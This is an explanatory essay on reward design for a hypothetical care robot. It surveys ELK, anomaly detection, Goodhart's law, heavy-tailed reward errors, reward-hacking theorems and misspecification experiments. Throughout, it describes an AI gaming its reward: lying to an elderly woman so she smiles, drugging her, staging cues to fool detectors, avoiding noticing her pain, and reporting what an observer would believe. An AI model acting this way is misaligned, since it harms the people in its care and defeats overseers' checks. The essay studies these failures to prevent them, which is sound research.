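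At first Byrnes gave much of the credit to the fact that the brain stops updating its social feelings when nobody else is present. In 2026 he decided that he had overstated this. He writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that pausing the updates can by itself produce phobias and risk aversion, but doesn't produce kindness. In the Omega case, he says, the kindness comes from pointing the reward function at the right thing, which he identifies as "the belief that the aliens are happy".

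For Marta's robot, the corresponding target is the belief that Marta is happy. A reward that reads thoughts can still be unsafe. Some existing AI systems get a reward for curiosity, which depends on what the system already knows, and Byrnes thinks this reward makes alignment harder. The reading can also be wrong. If a certain pattern in the robot's world model produces reward, training may favour thoughts that contain the pattern without the belief, much as it favoured lies that Marta didn't notice. In the 2025 essay on scheming, Byrnes admits that he hadn't explained how his pessimistic argument fails for rewards that read thoughts. His best evidence that it does fail is that most people have such rewards and are fairly decent, but no person has yet had the abilities of a superintelligence.

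### Finding the right belief

Yudkowsky's reply to Legg also raised a difficulty for the belief-based design. He said that an apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource, and that no single deep abstraction is the correct one for it. Marta's happy afternoons also fit several concepts, because she feels pleased, looks pleased and would say she was pleased, and Ines would agree. A capable robot would have a separate concept for each of these, and engineers have to connect the reward to the concept of Marta feeling pleased.

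In 2023, Byrnes considered a similar plan in *Plan for mediocre alignment*. Programmers would search the AI's world model for a concept such as human flourishing and make the AI strongly desire it. He worried that they might instead find the concept of a person saying the words "human flourishing", or of somebody saying them in a YouTube video. He said at the time that he didn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future, and by 2025 he had become more pessimistic.

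He also doesn't expect programmers to succeed by building the concept themselves. They could easily list emotions, but the hard part is how each one relates to sights, sounds and situations, which has to be learned. So they have to look for a concept that the AI has already learned, using examples to guide the search. They might collect recordings of Marta, label the ones in which she is happy, and train a predictor of those labels on the robot's internal activity.

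In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain how such training could produce the wrong predictor. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to forecast what the camera will show next. The AI then takes whichever actions lead to footage that people would like. The actions are often too complicated for anyone to follow. They might keep a thief out, or let the thief in and put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

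In the second case, the predictor has to represent the trick somehow, or it couldn't have forecast what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues want to add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on easy cases, where people know the answer, and hope it keeps answering truthfully in hard ones.

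Two different reporters would pass this training. One, called the direct translator, finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The two agree on easy cases because people are right about those. When a picture hides the empty pedestal, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

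In Marta's flat, the direct translator would report how she feels, and the human simulator would report how she would seem to somebody watching the recording. If the human simulator supplied the reward, the design would only look belief-based. The robot would have a belief about Marta's feelings, but its reward would depend on its belief about what an observer would think. It would again be rewarded for the smile for the imaginary nurse if the recording left out the lie.

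Mistaken labels make this outcome more likely. The panel labelled all 100 of Marta's smiling clips as happy, including the 15 in which she was hiding pain. Training on those labels would favour the human simulator over the direct translator, because the simulator reproduces the panel's mistakes. If the engineers managed to remove those 15 clips, both would match all 85 remaining labels, and the labels alone would give no reason to choose either.

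Christiano and colleagues think it is good to have many independent sensors, but they give two reasons for not relying on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat them all, and the researchers would rather not live in a world where people have to keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

A comment under *some hacky elk ideas* explains why even excellent sensors may be of little use. After successful tampering, the readings can be identical to those taken without tampering. The predictor knows about the tampering from earlier signs that people don't know to look for. Suppose the robot has worked out over hundreds of afternoons that a certain waltz makes Marta smile from habit and leaves her rather sad. A perfect recording would show her smile, but not the sadness that the robot has learned to expect.

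The same page discusses withholding one whole kind of data from the system and using it as a check. This works best when faking the withheld data requires different actions from faking the rest. Marta's engineers might leave her sleep recordings out of the reward and examine them privately once a month. That could expose the waltz, but it would help less with morphine, which changes her sleep as well as her smile.

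In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues turned the problem into a test for language models. They built four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether some outcome occurred. In some examples, every measurement is positive only because of tampering, and the task is to distinguish these from real successes. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. This is direct evidence that people can sometimes get information from a model that the measurements don't provide. The test is only an analogy for Marta's robot, because the tampering was already written into the examples and no planner was searching for new ways to tamper.

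*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) approaches the question mathematically. It represents the training situation as a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. In its example, an AI answers questions about the weather. Sunshine, *Y*, affects the measurements *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃, which both the AI and its developers can see. The training score, *U*, can depend only on what the developers observe, and nobody measures sunshine itself, so the diagram has arrows from *Y* to the measurements but none from *Y* to *U*. For Marta's robot, *Y* would be how her hip feels, and the measurements would be her face, pulse and sleep.

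They prove that no training based on feedback about the AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof applies to training that can't choose between AIs that all perform optimally, including when their circumstances change. Such training may yield an AI that simulates the people evaluating it, as Christiano and colleagues feared, though the theorem doesn't imply that this is likely. The theorem also covers only training that depends on behaviour, which leaves open whether looking inside the AI could help. But the predictor's internals were available in the vault example too, and correct answers on easy cases still didn't determine how the reporter would use those internals.

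Friedl and colleagues also describe a wind gauge that jams and always shows no wind. If the developers check the AI's answers against another weather station, a capable AI stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from its other measurements. Nobody has a comparable independent check for Marta's feelings. Superhuman perception makes this problem more serious. The robot's beliefs about her would be more accurate, but a larger share of them would be impossible to check, because the robot would notice things that no labeller could confirm.

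A possible way around this is to examine how the AI reaches a prediction as well as what it predicts. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this approach to the diamond. The AI might ordinarily expect to see the diamond because it expects the diamond to be there, but on the day of a theft it would do so because it expects someone to interfere with the camera. Engineers could treat this change in reasons as an alarm without knowing what it meant. Similarly, they could raise an alarm if the robot began to predict Marta's smiles from the waltz rather than from relief of her pain. But reasons also change when nothing is wrong, as they would the first time her great-grandson visited and the robot predicted a smile for a completely new reason.

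### Looking away

Suppose the engineers have solved all of this, and the reward depends on whether the robot believes that Marta is happy. Even then, the robot can strengthen that belief either by helping her or by avoiding finding out that she needs help.

People avoid sympathy both by shifting their attention and by changing what they believe about the sufferer. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant for us, which gives us a reason to avoid feeling sympathy. The simplest method is to look elsewhere and think about something else. We can also attend to someone without really seeing them as a person, for example by concentrating on a deformity instead of the face. Or we can come to regard them as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade ourselves that they're doing fine. Byrnes counts indifference to the suffering of slaves among these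 failures of sympathy, which suggests that seeing someone suffer isn't always enough to make us sympathize.

Psychologists have described something similar in people, who must recognise that somebody has a mind before they can empathise with them (Fiske, 2009, *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization*). They first categorise the other as human, and then distinguish social groups by how warm and competent they seem. A robot's engineers, however, could specify that Marta always counts as a person and a friend. That would remove some of the robot's ways to escape sympathy, but it could still look elsewhere.

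Whether it would gain by doing so depends on whether its reward is based on the sign or on its own belief. Suppose the reward is −10 times its confidence that Marta is in pain, and it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she is in pain tonight. If it stays in the kitchen, it gets −3. If it goes to look, there is a 30 per cent chance of −10 and a 70 per cent chance of 0, which also averages −3. A robot that reasons correctly can't expect a higher reward from not looking, because its estimate already accounts for the bad news it might avoid. If it can relieve her pain half the time, looking raises the average to −1.5, so it has a reason to go.

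In Byrnes's account of human sympathy, however, the circuit responds only while one is thinking of a person, and *c* in the earlier formula drops to zero otherwise. With that design, a robot that stays in the kitchen and thinks about the washing-up gets 0, which is better than −1.5, so it never goes to look. If this arithmetic is right, copying the human circuit would also copy the temptation not to look. Engineers could instead make the reward depend at all times on the robot's belief about Marta, whatever else it was thinking about. That might be difficult to build, because most of what a system knows isn't active at any one moment, and a brain-like AI partly chooses what to think about.

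Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that they like to imagine themselves as compassionate, because others would admire them for it, and that anxiety keeps bringing their attention back to the problem. Humans also have a general drive to think about other people and spend time with them. An AI designer might have to supply substitutes for all of these.

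The robot could go further and deliberately convince itself that Marta is happy. In *Plan for mediocre alignment*, Byrnes argues that an AI wouldn't want to do this. Someone who loves the moon and hears that a villain plans to blow it up wouldn't tape a paper circle to the ceiling and train himself to believe it was the moon. He would judge that idea by what he values now, and it wouldn't save the real moon. A robot that cares about Marta would likewise see that convincing itself she is happy would leave her in pain.

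This is a good answer for the design Byrnes had in mind, in which programmers install a desire and then prevent further training from replacing it, but it is weaker when a belief-based reward keeps training the robot. If the robot accidentally became too optimistic about Marta, it would get extra reward, and its value function would shift a little towards whatever had led to the mistake. The robot could therefore learn to deceive itself without anyone planning it. Training would also counteract this by making the world model more accurate, and no experiment shows which effect would be stronger in a brain-like AGI.

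### A true belief that she is blissful

Basing the reward on what the robot believes would not stop it from drugging Marta, because after the injection it would correctly believe that she felt wonderful. Byrnes lists other actions that sympathy alone favours, such as slipping a magical antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes, or interrupting people whose struggle means a lot to them. He also mentions the historical practice of giving unhappy people lobotomies.

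The engineers could instead tie the reward to a different belief, such as the robot's estimate of whether Marta's life is going well, or whether she would agree to what it is doing. Her refusal of the drug would then count against giving it to her. But these concepts are harder to pin down than pleasure. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that we overestimate how well a concept like human flourishing would carry over to strange new situations. When we judge whether an unfamiliar future counts as flourishing, we largely consult our own feelings about whether it seems good, so the concept seems to give sensible answers wherever we apply it. An AI without human feelings would have only the associations it had learned, and those might lead it to odd conclusions.

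A commenter on that essay was less worried, arguing that models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions that come from a mixture of human writing and later training. Byrnes had partly anticipated this in a footnote about asking a language model whether a science-fiction scenario counts as flourishing. He doesn't regard such scenarios as truly new to the model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Both may be right, about different cases. Whether Marta should get the drug is a familiar kind of question, and a robot that had read what people have written about consent would probably understand why she refused. But an implant that slowly changed what she wanted might raise a new kind of question.

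### Whether to keep correcting the labels

Even a correctly labelled belief may not stay correct. Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of learning in a brain-like AI. Being told that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes your picture of the world but not your desires. If you try a new activity and enjoy it, you acquire a desire. The predictors that respond to Marta's happiness belong with the second kind, because they produce what Byrnes calls visceral reactions, immediate responses to a thought as good or bad. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he calls the choice of whether to keep training these predictors the "visceral reaction updating dilemma".

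Suppose the engineers continue. Every month, labellers watch recordings of Marta and mark how she seems, and the predictors learn from the marks. Over time the robot's reward comes to closely match what the labellers write, including their mistakes. The labellers make few mistakes while life in the flat stays much as it was. But a capable robot brings about new situations, with new drugs and devices, and in line with Goodhart's law, it sooner or later reaches one in which the labels no longer match Marta's happiness.

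Now suppose the labelling stops. When it does, the robot has a single concept for Marta's quiet evenings by the window, and the labellers have marked those evenings as content. A year later, the robot has learned to tell contentment from resignation, and it rarely uses the old concept. The predictor might respond to both new concepts, only one, or neither, even though nobody has staged anything and the robot understands Marta better than it used to. Superhuman perception may make this problem worse, because an AI that learns quickly about people will sooner replace the concepts it had when the labels were made.

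Byrnes leans towards continuing because people do too, and societies have never fixed their values permanently. An AI with foresight might also take care to preserve whatever it already valued. His favoured plan is for the AI to advise people about new technologies before anyone deploys them. This would postpone some of the trouble but not all, because he believes an AI's concepts could change through hard thinking about philosophy even if nothing around it changed.

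A commenter under *Reward Function Design* suggested that an AI could treat the reward as evidence about something of value that it can't observe directly, rather than as the thing it tries to get, which is the usual picture. This could make continued training less dangerous. The robot would treat a mark of "content" as a fallible report about Marta, and it would hesitate before doing anything irreversible that only the marks supported. This seems promising, but the robot would need to know how the marks go wrong. If it also learned that from the labellers, it would inherit the mistakes they don't know they make.

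Hibbard's hard-wired recogniser of 2001 amounts to choosing the stopping side of the dilemma. In 2004 he switched to a recogniser that keeps learning, which amounts to continuing. He argued that a fixed recogniser would fall behind a changing world, which is close to Byrnes's objection to stopping. But the new design has the problem that comes with continuing, because the recogniser's teachers live with the AI whose reward depends on what they teach.

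Separating the recogniser from the part that learns how to act, as Hibbard did, doesn't fully protect it, because the acting part influences which examples the recogniser learns from. Marta's robot could exploit this without frightening or drugging her, by asking her in front of the nurse whether she is enjoying herself. She would say yes, because she doesn't like to make a fuss, and the recogniser would learn to count her polite smile as happiness.

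Hibbard later proposed evaluating outcomes from the perspective of people at a different time. This would help if the judge were Marta as she was a year ago, whom the robot can no longer influence. But she had never heard of some of the things the robot can do now. To apply her judgement to them, the robot would have to work out what she would have meant, a difficulty Hibbard had hoped to avoid by letting the recogniser keep learning.

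## The mathematics of better detection against wider search

Sharper detection and wider search can both be good for Marta, or the wider search can undo the gains from sharper detection. Two small models show which assumptions lead to each outcome. Their numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities in a brain-like AGI.

In both models, the robot thinks of a number of plans for Marta's afternoon, correctly predicts the cues each would produce, and carries out the plan with the highest score.

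### When every score is slightly wrong

The noisy-score model assumes that Marta's welfare varies across plans according to a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average plan gives her an afternoon of 0, and a plan at 2 beats about 98 per cent of the others. The robot reads *k* cues, such as her face, voice and pulse. Each cue equals her welfare plus a normally distributed error with variance 1. The errors have nothing to do with her welfare, but the errors of any two cues have a correlation of 0.2, because her politeness, for example, affects both her face and her voice. The score is the average of the cues, which gives

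variance of the averaged error = 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ *k*

correlation between score and welfare = 1 ÷ √(1.2 + 0.8 ÷ *k*)

The correlation is 0.71 for one cue and 0.88 for ten. Adding more cues can never raise it above 0.91, because averaging doesn't remove the error that the cues share. The optimists' point that many cues are harder to fake than one therefore depends heavily on how independent the cues' errors are. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, ten cues would reach only 0.74.

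If the robot can measure welfare perfectly, the best of 1,000 random plans has an average welfare of 3.24. With imperfect cues, the winning plan's expected welfare is 3.24 times the correlation, or about 2.29 for one cue, 2.87 for ten and 2.96 for an unlimited number. If the robot considers a million plans, these figures rise to 3.44, 4.30 and 4.44. Better perception and wider search both help, and a robot with one cue and a million plans does better for Marta than one with perfect perception and a thousand plans.

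The winning score still exaggerates Marta's welfare. With one cue and 1,000 plans, it averages 4.58, twice the welfare she gets. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this effect with an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The robot could correct for the exaggeration by halving every score, but the same plan would win.

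The score also becomes worse at ranking the best plans. With one cue, its correlation with welfare is 0.71 across all plans but only about 0.25 among the top one in a thousand. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that with normal distributions this correlation falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, while welfare rises without limit. They call this "benign" Goodhart. Their proof allows the error to depend on welfare, as long as the two are jointly normal and welfare varies more than the error.

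### When a few scores are completely wrong

The staged-cue model assumes that a fraction *p* of all plans stage the cues perfectly and so outscore every honest plan. If the robot draws *N* plans at random, the chance that it meets at least one staged plan, and therefore chooses one, is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When *p* is one in a million, this chance is 0.1 per cent for a thousand plans and 63 per cent for a million. If the engineers improve the detector so that *p* falls a hundredfold, the chance for a million plans drops to 1 per cent. But a billion plans would still contain about ten fakes. The outcome depends on *N* times *p*, so searching a hundred times as many plans cancels a hundredfold improvement in the detector.

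Putting the models together shows what this does to Marta. Suppose the honest plans have scores based on ten noisy cues, and a staged plan leaves her with an average afternoon of 0. Her expected welfare is then:

| Plans considered | One plan in a million is staged | One plan in 100 million is staged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.86 | 2.87 |
| 100,000 | 3.51 | 3.87 |
| 1 million | 1.58 | 4.26 |
| 100 million | 0.00 | 1.86 |

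Searching more widely at first improves Marta's afternoon and then makes it worse. She does best when the robot considers about 50,000 plans with the worse detector, or nearly four million with the better one. The better detector makes a much wider search safe, but the robot should still stop at some point. The decline is steeper if staged plans are harmful. If each left her at −10, and the robot used the worse detector to search a million plans, the expected value of her afternoon would be about −4.7.

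Khalaf and colleagues prove something similar about chatbots that generate several answers and return the one with the highest score. Under certain conditions on the scores, the true quality of the chosen answer changes direction at most once as the number of answers grows. They call this theorem the "inevitability" of reward hacking, which is a little strong, since it also allows quality to keep improving.

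A staged plan can also do damage without getting the highest score. Policy gradient methods train an AI by making its higher-scoring actions more likely. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that, with these methods, a bad action can slow progress if it scores above the AI's current average but below the best action, because training may stall near it. Marta's robot might spend months putting on the old comedy programme before it learned to help with her physiotherapy.

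### Why deliberate search finds more fakes

The staged-cue model assumes that the robot draws plans at random, but a planner builds on the better plans it has already tried. Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to dim the lamp and whether to put on a waltz, and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations stages Marta's cues perfectly. Random sampling would take about a million attempts on average to find it. But if each right choice raises the score a little regardless of the others, a planner can settle the choices one at a time and reach the staged plan after 20 comparisons.

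This works only if the score rises along the way. If the first 19 right choices didn't change the score, the planner would have to guess. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong, suggests that errors are often easy to reach. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) studies classifiers that distinguish between points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres. Even when a classifier was wrong on fewer than one in 10 million random points, so that random testing would almost never find an error, most points were close to a misclassified point.

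In that example, the only way to make the classifier much more robust was to reduce its error rate, which favours better detection. But the error rate had to fall a great deal to push the errors even slightly further away.

Superhuman perception may also give a planner more to manipulate. Sharper cameras and additional sensors increase the number of input dimensions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes proofs that, under certain assumptions about the data, the change needed to fool a classifier shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. However, *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist when each class of data occupies a small, concentrated region. Pictures of real faces are a tiny part of all possible pictures, so face detectors may be closer to this case.

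Knowing how the detector works helps a planner even more than following a trail does. If Marta's robot knows what raises the score, it can start from the score it wants and work back to actions that would produce it. If one in a hundred of the plans it considers this way stages her cues, it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such plan among the first 300.

So *p* depends on the planner as well as the detector. A better detector lowers *p* by rejecting more fakes, and a planner that understands the detector raises it by proposing more of them. In a brain-like AGI, better perception could have both effects, and we can't tell from the model which would be larger. A belief-based reward could remove the fakes that the robot knows are fake, such as the lie about the nurse, if engineers managed to connect the reward to the right belief.

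### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy. It uses the term "regulator" for the person or institution that chooses the proxy. For Marta's robot, the engineers are the regulator.

The effect in the noisy-score model is called regressional Goodhart. Selecting plans with high scores also selects plans whose errors raised their scores, so the winning plan is worse than its score indicates. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct the inflated score if one knows how large the errors usually are.

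In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to situations unlike those in which people observed the link between the proxy and the goal. The proxy may rest on a simplification that was harmless in ordinary cases, or the link itself may change. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. On ordinary days, more smiling may mean that Marta is having a better time, but nine hours of unbroken smiling would make Ines suspect that Marta was ill. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as it scales up.

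Causal Goodhart comes from intervening on a measure. A teacher who alters the marks on a test doesn't improve anybody's learning, and afterwards the marks no longer show who has learned what. This happens even if the teacher understands how marks relate to learning. Similarly, when Marta's robot tells her that the nurse is watching, it changes her smile, but not by changing her welfare.

Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. Its best-known form, the cobra effect, is named after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras until people began breeding them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the effect, an incentive adds the regulator's measure to the agent's existing goals. The agent then finds a factor that affects the measure, one the regulator overlooked because it had never varied. If Marta's morphine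 dose stayed the same throughout testing, the engineers' data couldn't have shown how her smile would change when the robot altered the dose.

The noisy-score model fits regressional Goodhart, where better perception helps directly by shrinking the errors. The staged-cue model with a fixed *p* fits extremal Goodhart fairly well, since a wide search finds rare plans whose scores are badly wrong. In causal and adversarial Goodhart, the robot makes the fakes itself, so nobody can estimate *p* from ordinary cases. Measurements of weaker systems may not help much either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns that its results may not hold for adversarial Goodhart, because its models weren't capable of adversarial strategies.

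### Errors that are rare but enormous

The noisy-score model's result is so optimistic partly because its errors are normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. If a plan scores 10 on a single cue, welfare and error are most likely both about 5. Each exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million plans, but exceeds 10 only about once in 10^23.

Now suppose that the error exceeds a large number *x* with probability 1 ÷ *x*³, so that it exceeds 10 in one plan out of a thousand. Nearly every plan that scores 10 would therefore produce an ordinary afternoon and owes its score to a very large error. Selecting for even higher scores only selects for larger errors.

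The second kind of error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this difference can decide whether optimisation works. They write the proxy as true utility plus error and consider an agent that accepts only options whose proxy value exceeds a steadily rising threshold. If the error is independent of utility and its tail is sufficiently heavier than utility's, expected utility falls back to the average for all options, the same as choosing at random. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, expected utility rises without limit, provided utility has no upper limit.

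Kwa and colleagues also study a common safeguard. Companies that train chatbots on human ratings usually penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained and original models' probabilities. With heavy-tailed errors, this penalty can fail completely, because extremely high scores can raise the average even if they almost never occur. Suppose the original model scores above *x* with probability 1 ÷ *x*². Training could make scores above 1,000 occur once in a hundred attempts instead of once in a million, which would add about 20 to the average and produce a KL divergence of roughly 0.08. Making scores above a million occur once in 100,000 attempts would add the same 20, but with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015.

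Some ways of behaving can therefore earn an arbitrarily high average reward and stay arbitrarily close to the original system, yet be no more useful than it. This result doesn't require independence. It leaves open whether training would find such behaviour, which Kwa and colleagues say depends on how training proceeds. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, relaxing the penalty makes expected utility rise without limit.

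Independence matters even when the detector's errors are unbiased and light-tailed. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, adapted to Marta, welfare is standard normal, and the detector is perfect for afternoons better than 1 or worse than −1. For the afternoons in between, its errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4. Only one afternoon in a billion really reaches 6, but more than one in a thousand is middling and scores above 6 by mistake. A robot that accepts only very high scores will therefore almost always choose a middling afternoon. Kwa and colleagues state that expected welfare tends to 0 as the required score rises. The calculation actually gives 1, because better middling afternoons need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score. Their point still stands, since expected welfare never gets beyond the middling range.

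Dependence between the error and the goal can also make optimisation harmful, not just useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the errors are largest where the goal is lowest. Stricter selection then pushes the goal down to its minimum. In their example the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so a light tail isn't always reassuring. Morphine could behave like this if the doses that raised Marta's score the most were also the worst for her. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had already shown a related effect without such dependence. When the goal and the error both follow power laws and the error has the thicker tail, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

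The available evidence on real tails comes from language models, so it applies to a welfare detector only by analogy. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for chatbots. One model's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 chatbot-written texts but were harder to interpret on random text. A program that searched deliberately for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to produce the catastrophic effect, although it covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Other researchers have still seen quality decline under optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because errors and quality aren't independent.

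Capping the reward would prevent the catastrophic effect, though a sedated day could still reach the cap.

### Whether any proxy is safe to optimise

A stricter question is whether a proxy could be good enough that raising it never lowers welfare. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if one policy, or way of behaving, gets a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another.

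"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. But a proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, even though it gives no reward for the kitchen. It sometimes scores a better and a worse choice the same, but it never scores the worse one higher.

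This safety disappears once the robot can vary its behaviour freely. Suppose Marta gains 2 points of welfare from an hour of company and 1 from an hour of television, but the detector scores each at 1 point. If the robot replaces an hour of company with an hour and a half of television, using up some idle time, the score rises by 0.5 and her welfare falls by 0.5. If a better detector scores company at 1.9 points, the robot can still replace an hour of company with 1.95 hours of television, which raises the score by 0.05 and lowers her welfare by 0.05. Some exchange of this kind exists unless the detector scores the two activities in exactly the right ratio.

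Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. A policy can include probabilities, such as fetching the heat pad 30 per cent of the time, and its value is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the robot takes each action in each situation. If the robot can adjust all these probabilities slightly, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The same holds if we consider only policies that are already close to the best.

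According to one theorem, any finite list of policies has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this theorem by adding a condition that excludes a degenerate case. Even then, engineers would have to find the proxy, and to check it they would need to know how the true reward ranks the policies on the list.

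The theorem is less alarming than it may sound. In the television example, the better detector is just as hackable as the worse one, but the harm from the exchange is ten times smaller. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. They note that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, and that the definition treats dangerous disagreements the same as harmless ones, such as a low score for brilliant behaviour the AI would never have discovered. Their proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that we can't tell from hackability whether the AI's eventual behaviour will be beneficial or harmful.

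Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts for part of its analysis. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it leads to a worse result than that policy. This is closer to what most people would worry about. But if the reference policy was to leave Marta alone, a robot that staged her smiles and otherwise left her no worse off wouldn't count as hacking.

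### Stopping early and planning less far ahead

If a wider search eventually does harm, engineers could stop it before that point. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses this idea, which relies on bad plans being harder to find than good ones. But the paper suggests that a general limit on optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because such a limit would weaken planning everywhere. In the combined model, stopping at 1,000 plans would be safe with either detector, but with the better one it would give up about a third of the welfare available from searching a million.

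Engineers would also have to know where to stop optimising. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm estimates the turning point for chatbots from examples with both proxy and true scores, but nobody has true scores for Marta's welfare. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that because nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI, nobody can know the tail of the error or locate the breaking point in advance. They conclude that optimisation needs a principled limit. Their argument is a good reason for a safety margin, but it doesn't show how large the margin should be. They also consider harmful optimisation a plausible default, but the theorems don't establish this, because it depends on a judgement about real errors.

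Skalse and colleagues mention another option, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring share of plans instead of taking the best. If Marta's robot drew from the top 1 per cent, and one plan in a million was staged, the chance of picking a staged plan would be one in 10,000, however many plans it considered. With ten cues, her expected welfare would be about 2.36. That is less than the 2.87 she could get from the best of 1,000 honest plans, but much better than the 1.58 from the highest-scoring of a million plans. The guarantee fails if the planner has already filled the list with plans designed to score well on the detector.

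Engineers could also train the robot against many proxies. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) does this with a set of plausible rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. A plan that succeeds only because of a quirk in one detector would then score badly under others. The choice of set matters, because a fake that occurs once in a million plans hardly changes a correlation measured under ordinary conditions, so a smile caused by morphine might still score highly under every proxy in the set.

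Even a correct reward can lead to bad choices if the robot is wrong about what its actions will do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that errors in a world model cause reversals much like those of an imperfect reward, with some policies looking better in the model and turning out worse in reality. It also calculates how far ahead an AI can plan before these reversals may become large. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let *δ* be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next. If the engineers will tolerate a reversal worth up to 1 point on each side, the safe horizon is

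*H* = 1 + 1 ÷ √*δ*

An error of 1 per cent allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.01 per cent allows 101. If each step is an hour, making the robot's world model a hundred times more accurate extends safe planning from about half a day to about four days. Over longer horizons, the robot may still choose well, but this guarantee no longer applies.

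## Experiments that strengthen the detector or the optimiser

In the models above, how Marta's afternoon goes depends on whether the detector improves faster than the search. Nobody can test this in a brain-like AGI, but researchers can hold one fixed in a smaller system and strengthen the other, as they have done with simulated traffic, chatbots and a robot arm. These experiments are evidence by analogy, though the one with the robot arm is fairly close to the situation in Marta's flat.

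### Stronger agents under a flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, improved the agents but left their rewards flawed. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They paired each flawed reward with a true reward, which they never gave to the agent and used only to judge the result. They then trained agents with neural networks of different sizes. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

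For five of the nine rewards, larger networks scored lower on the true reward, and in four of those cases the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. In one traffic task, the true goal was short journeys, but the agent was rewarded for the cars' average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from the slip road with little disruption. Larger ones raised the average speed by stopping that car on the slip road for good, so that the more numerous cars on the main road never had to slow down.

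A sudden change like this gives little warning. Pan and colleagues tried simple methods for flagging a suspect agent by comparing it with a trusted one, and each method did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. Comparing the rewards beforehand wouldn't have helped much either, since the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases.

The other four rewards caused no such harm. One Riverraid agent was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also scored more points in the game because survival carried them past checkpoints. The researchers chose the flaws, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often flawed rewards go wrong.

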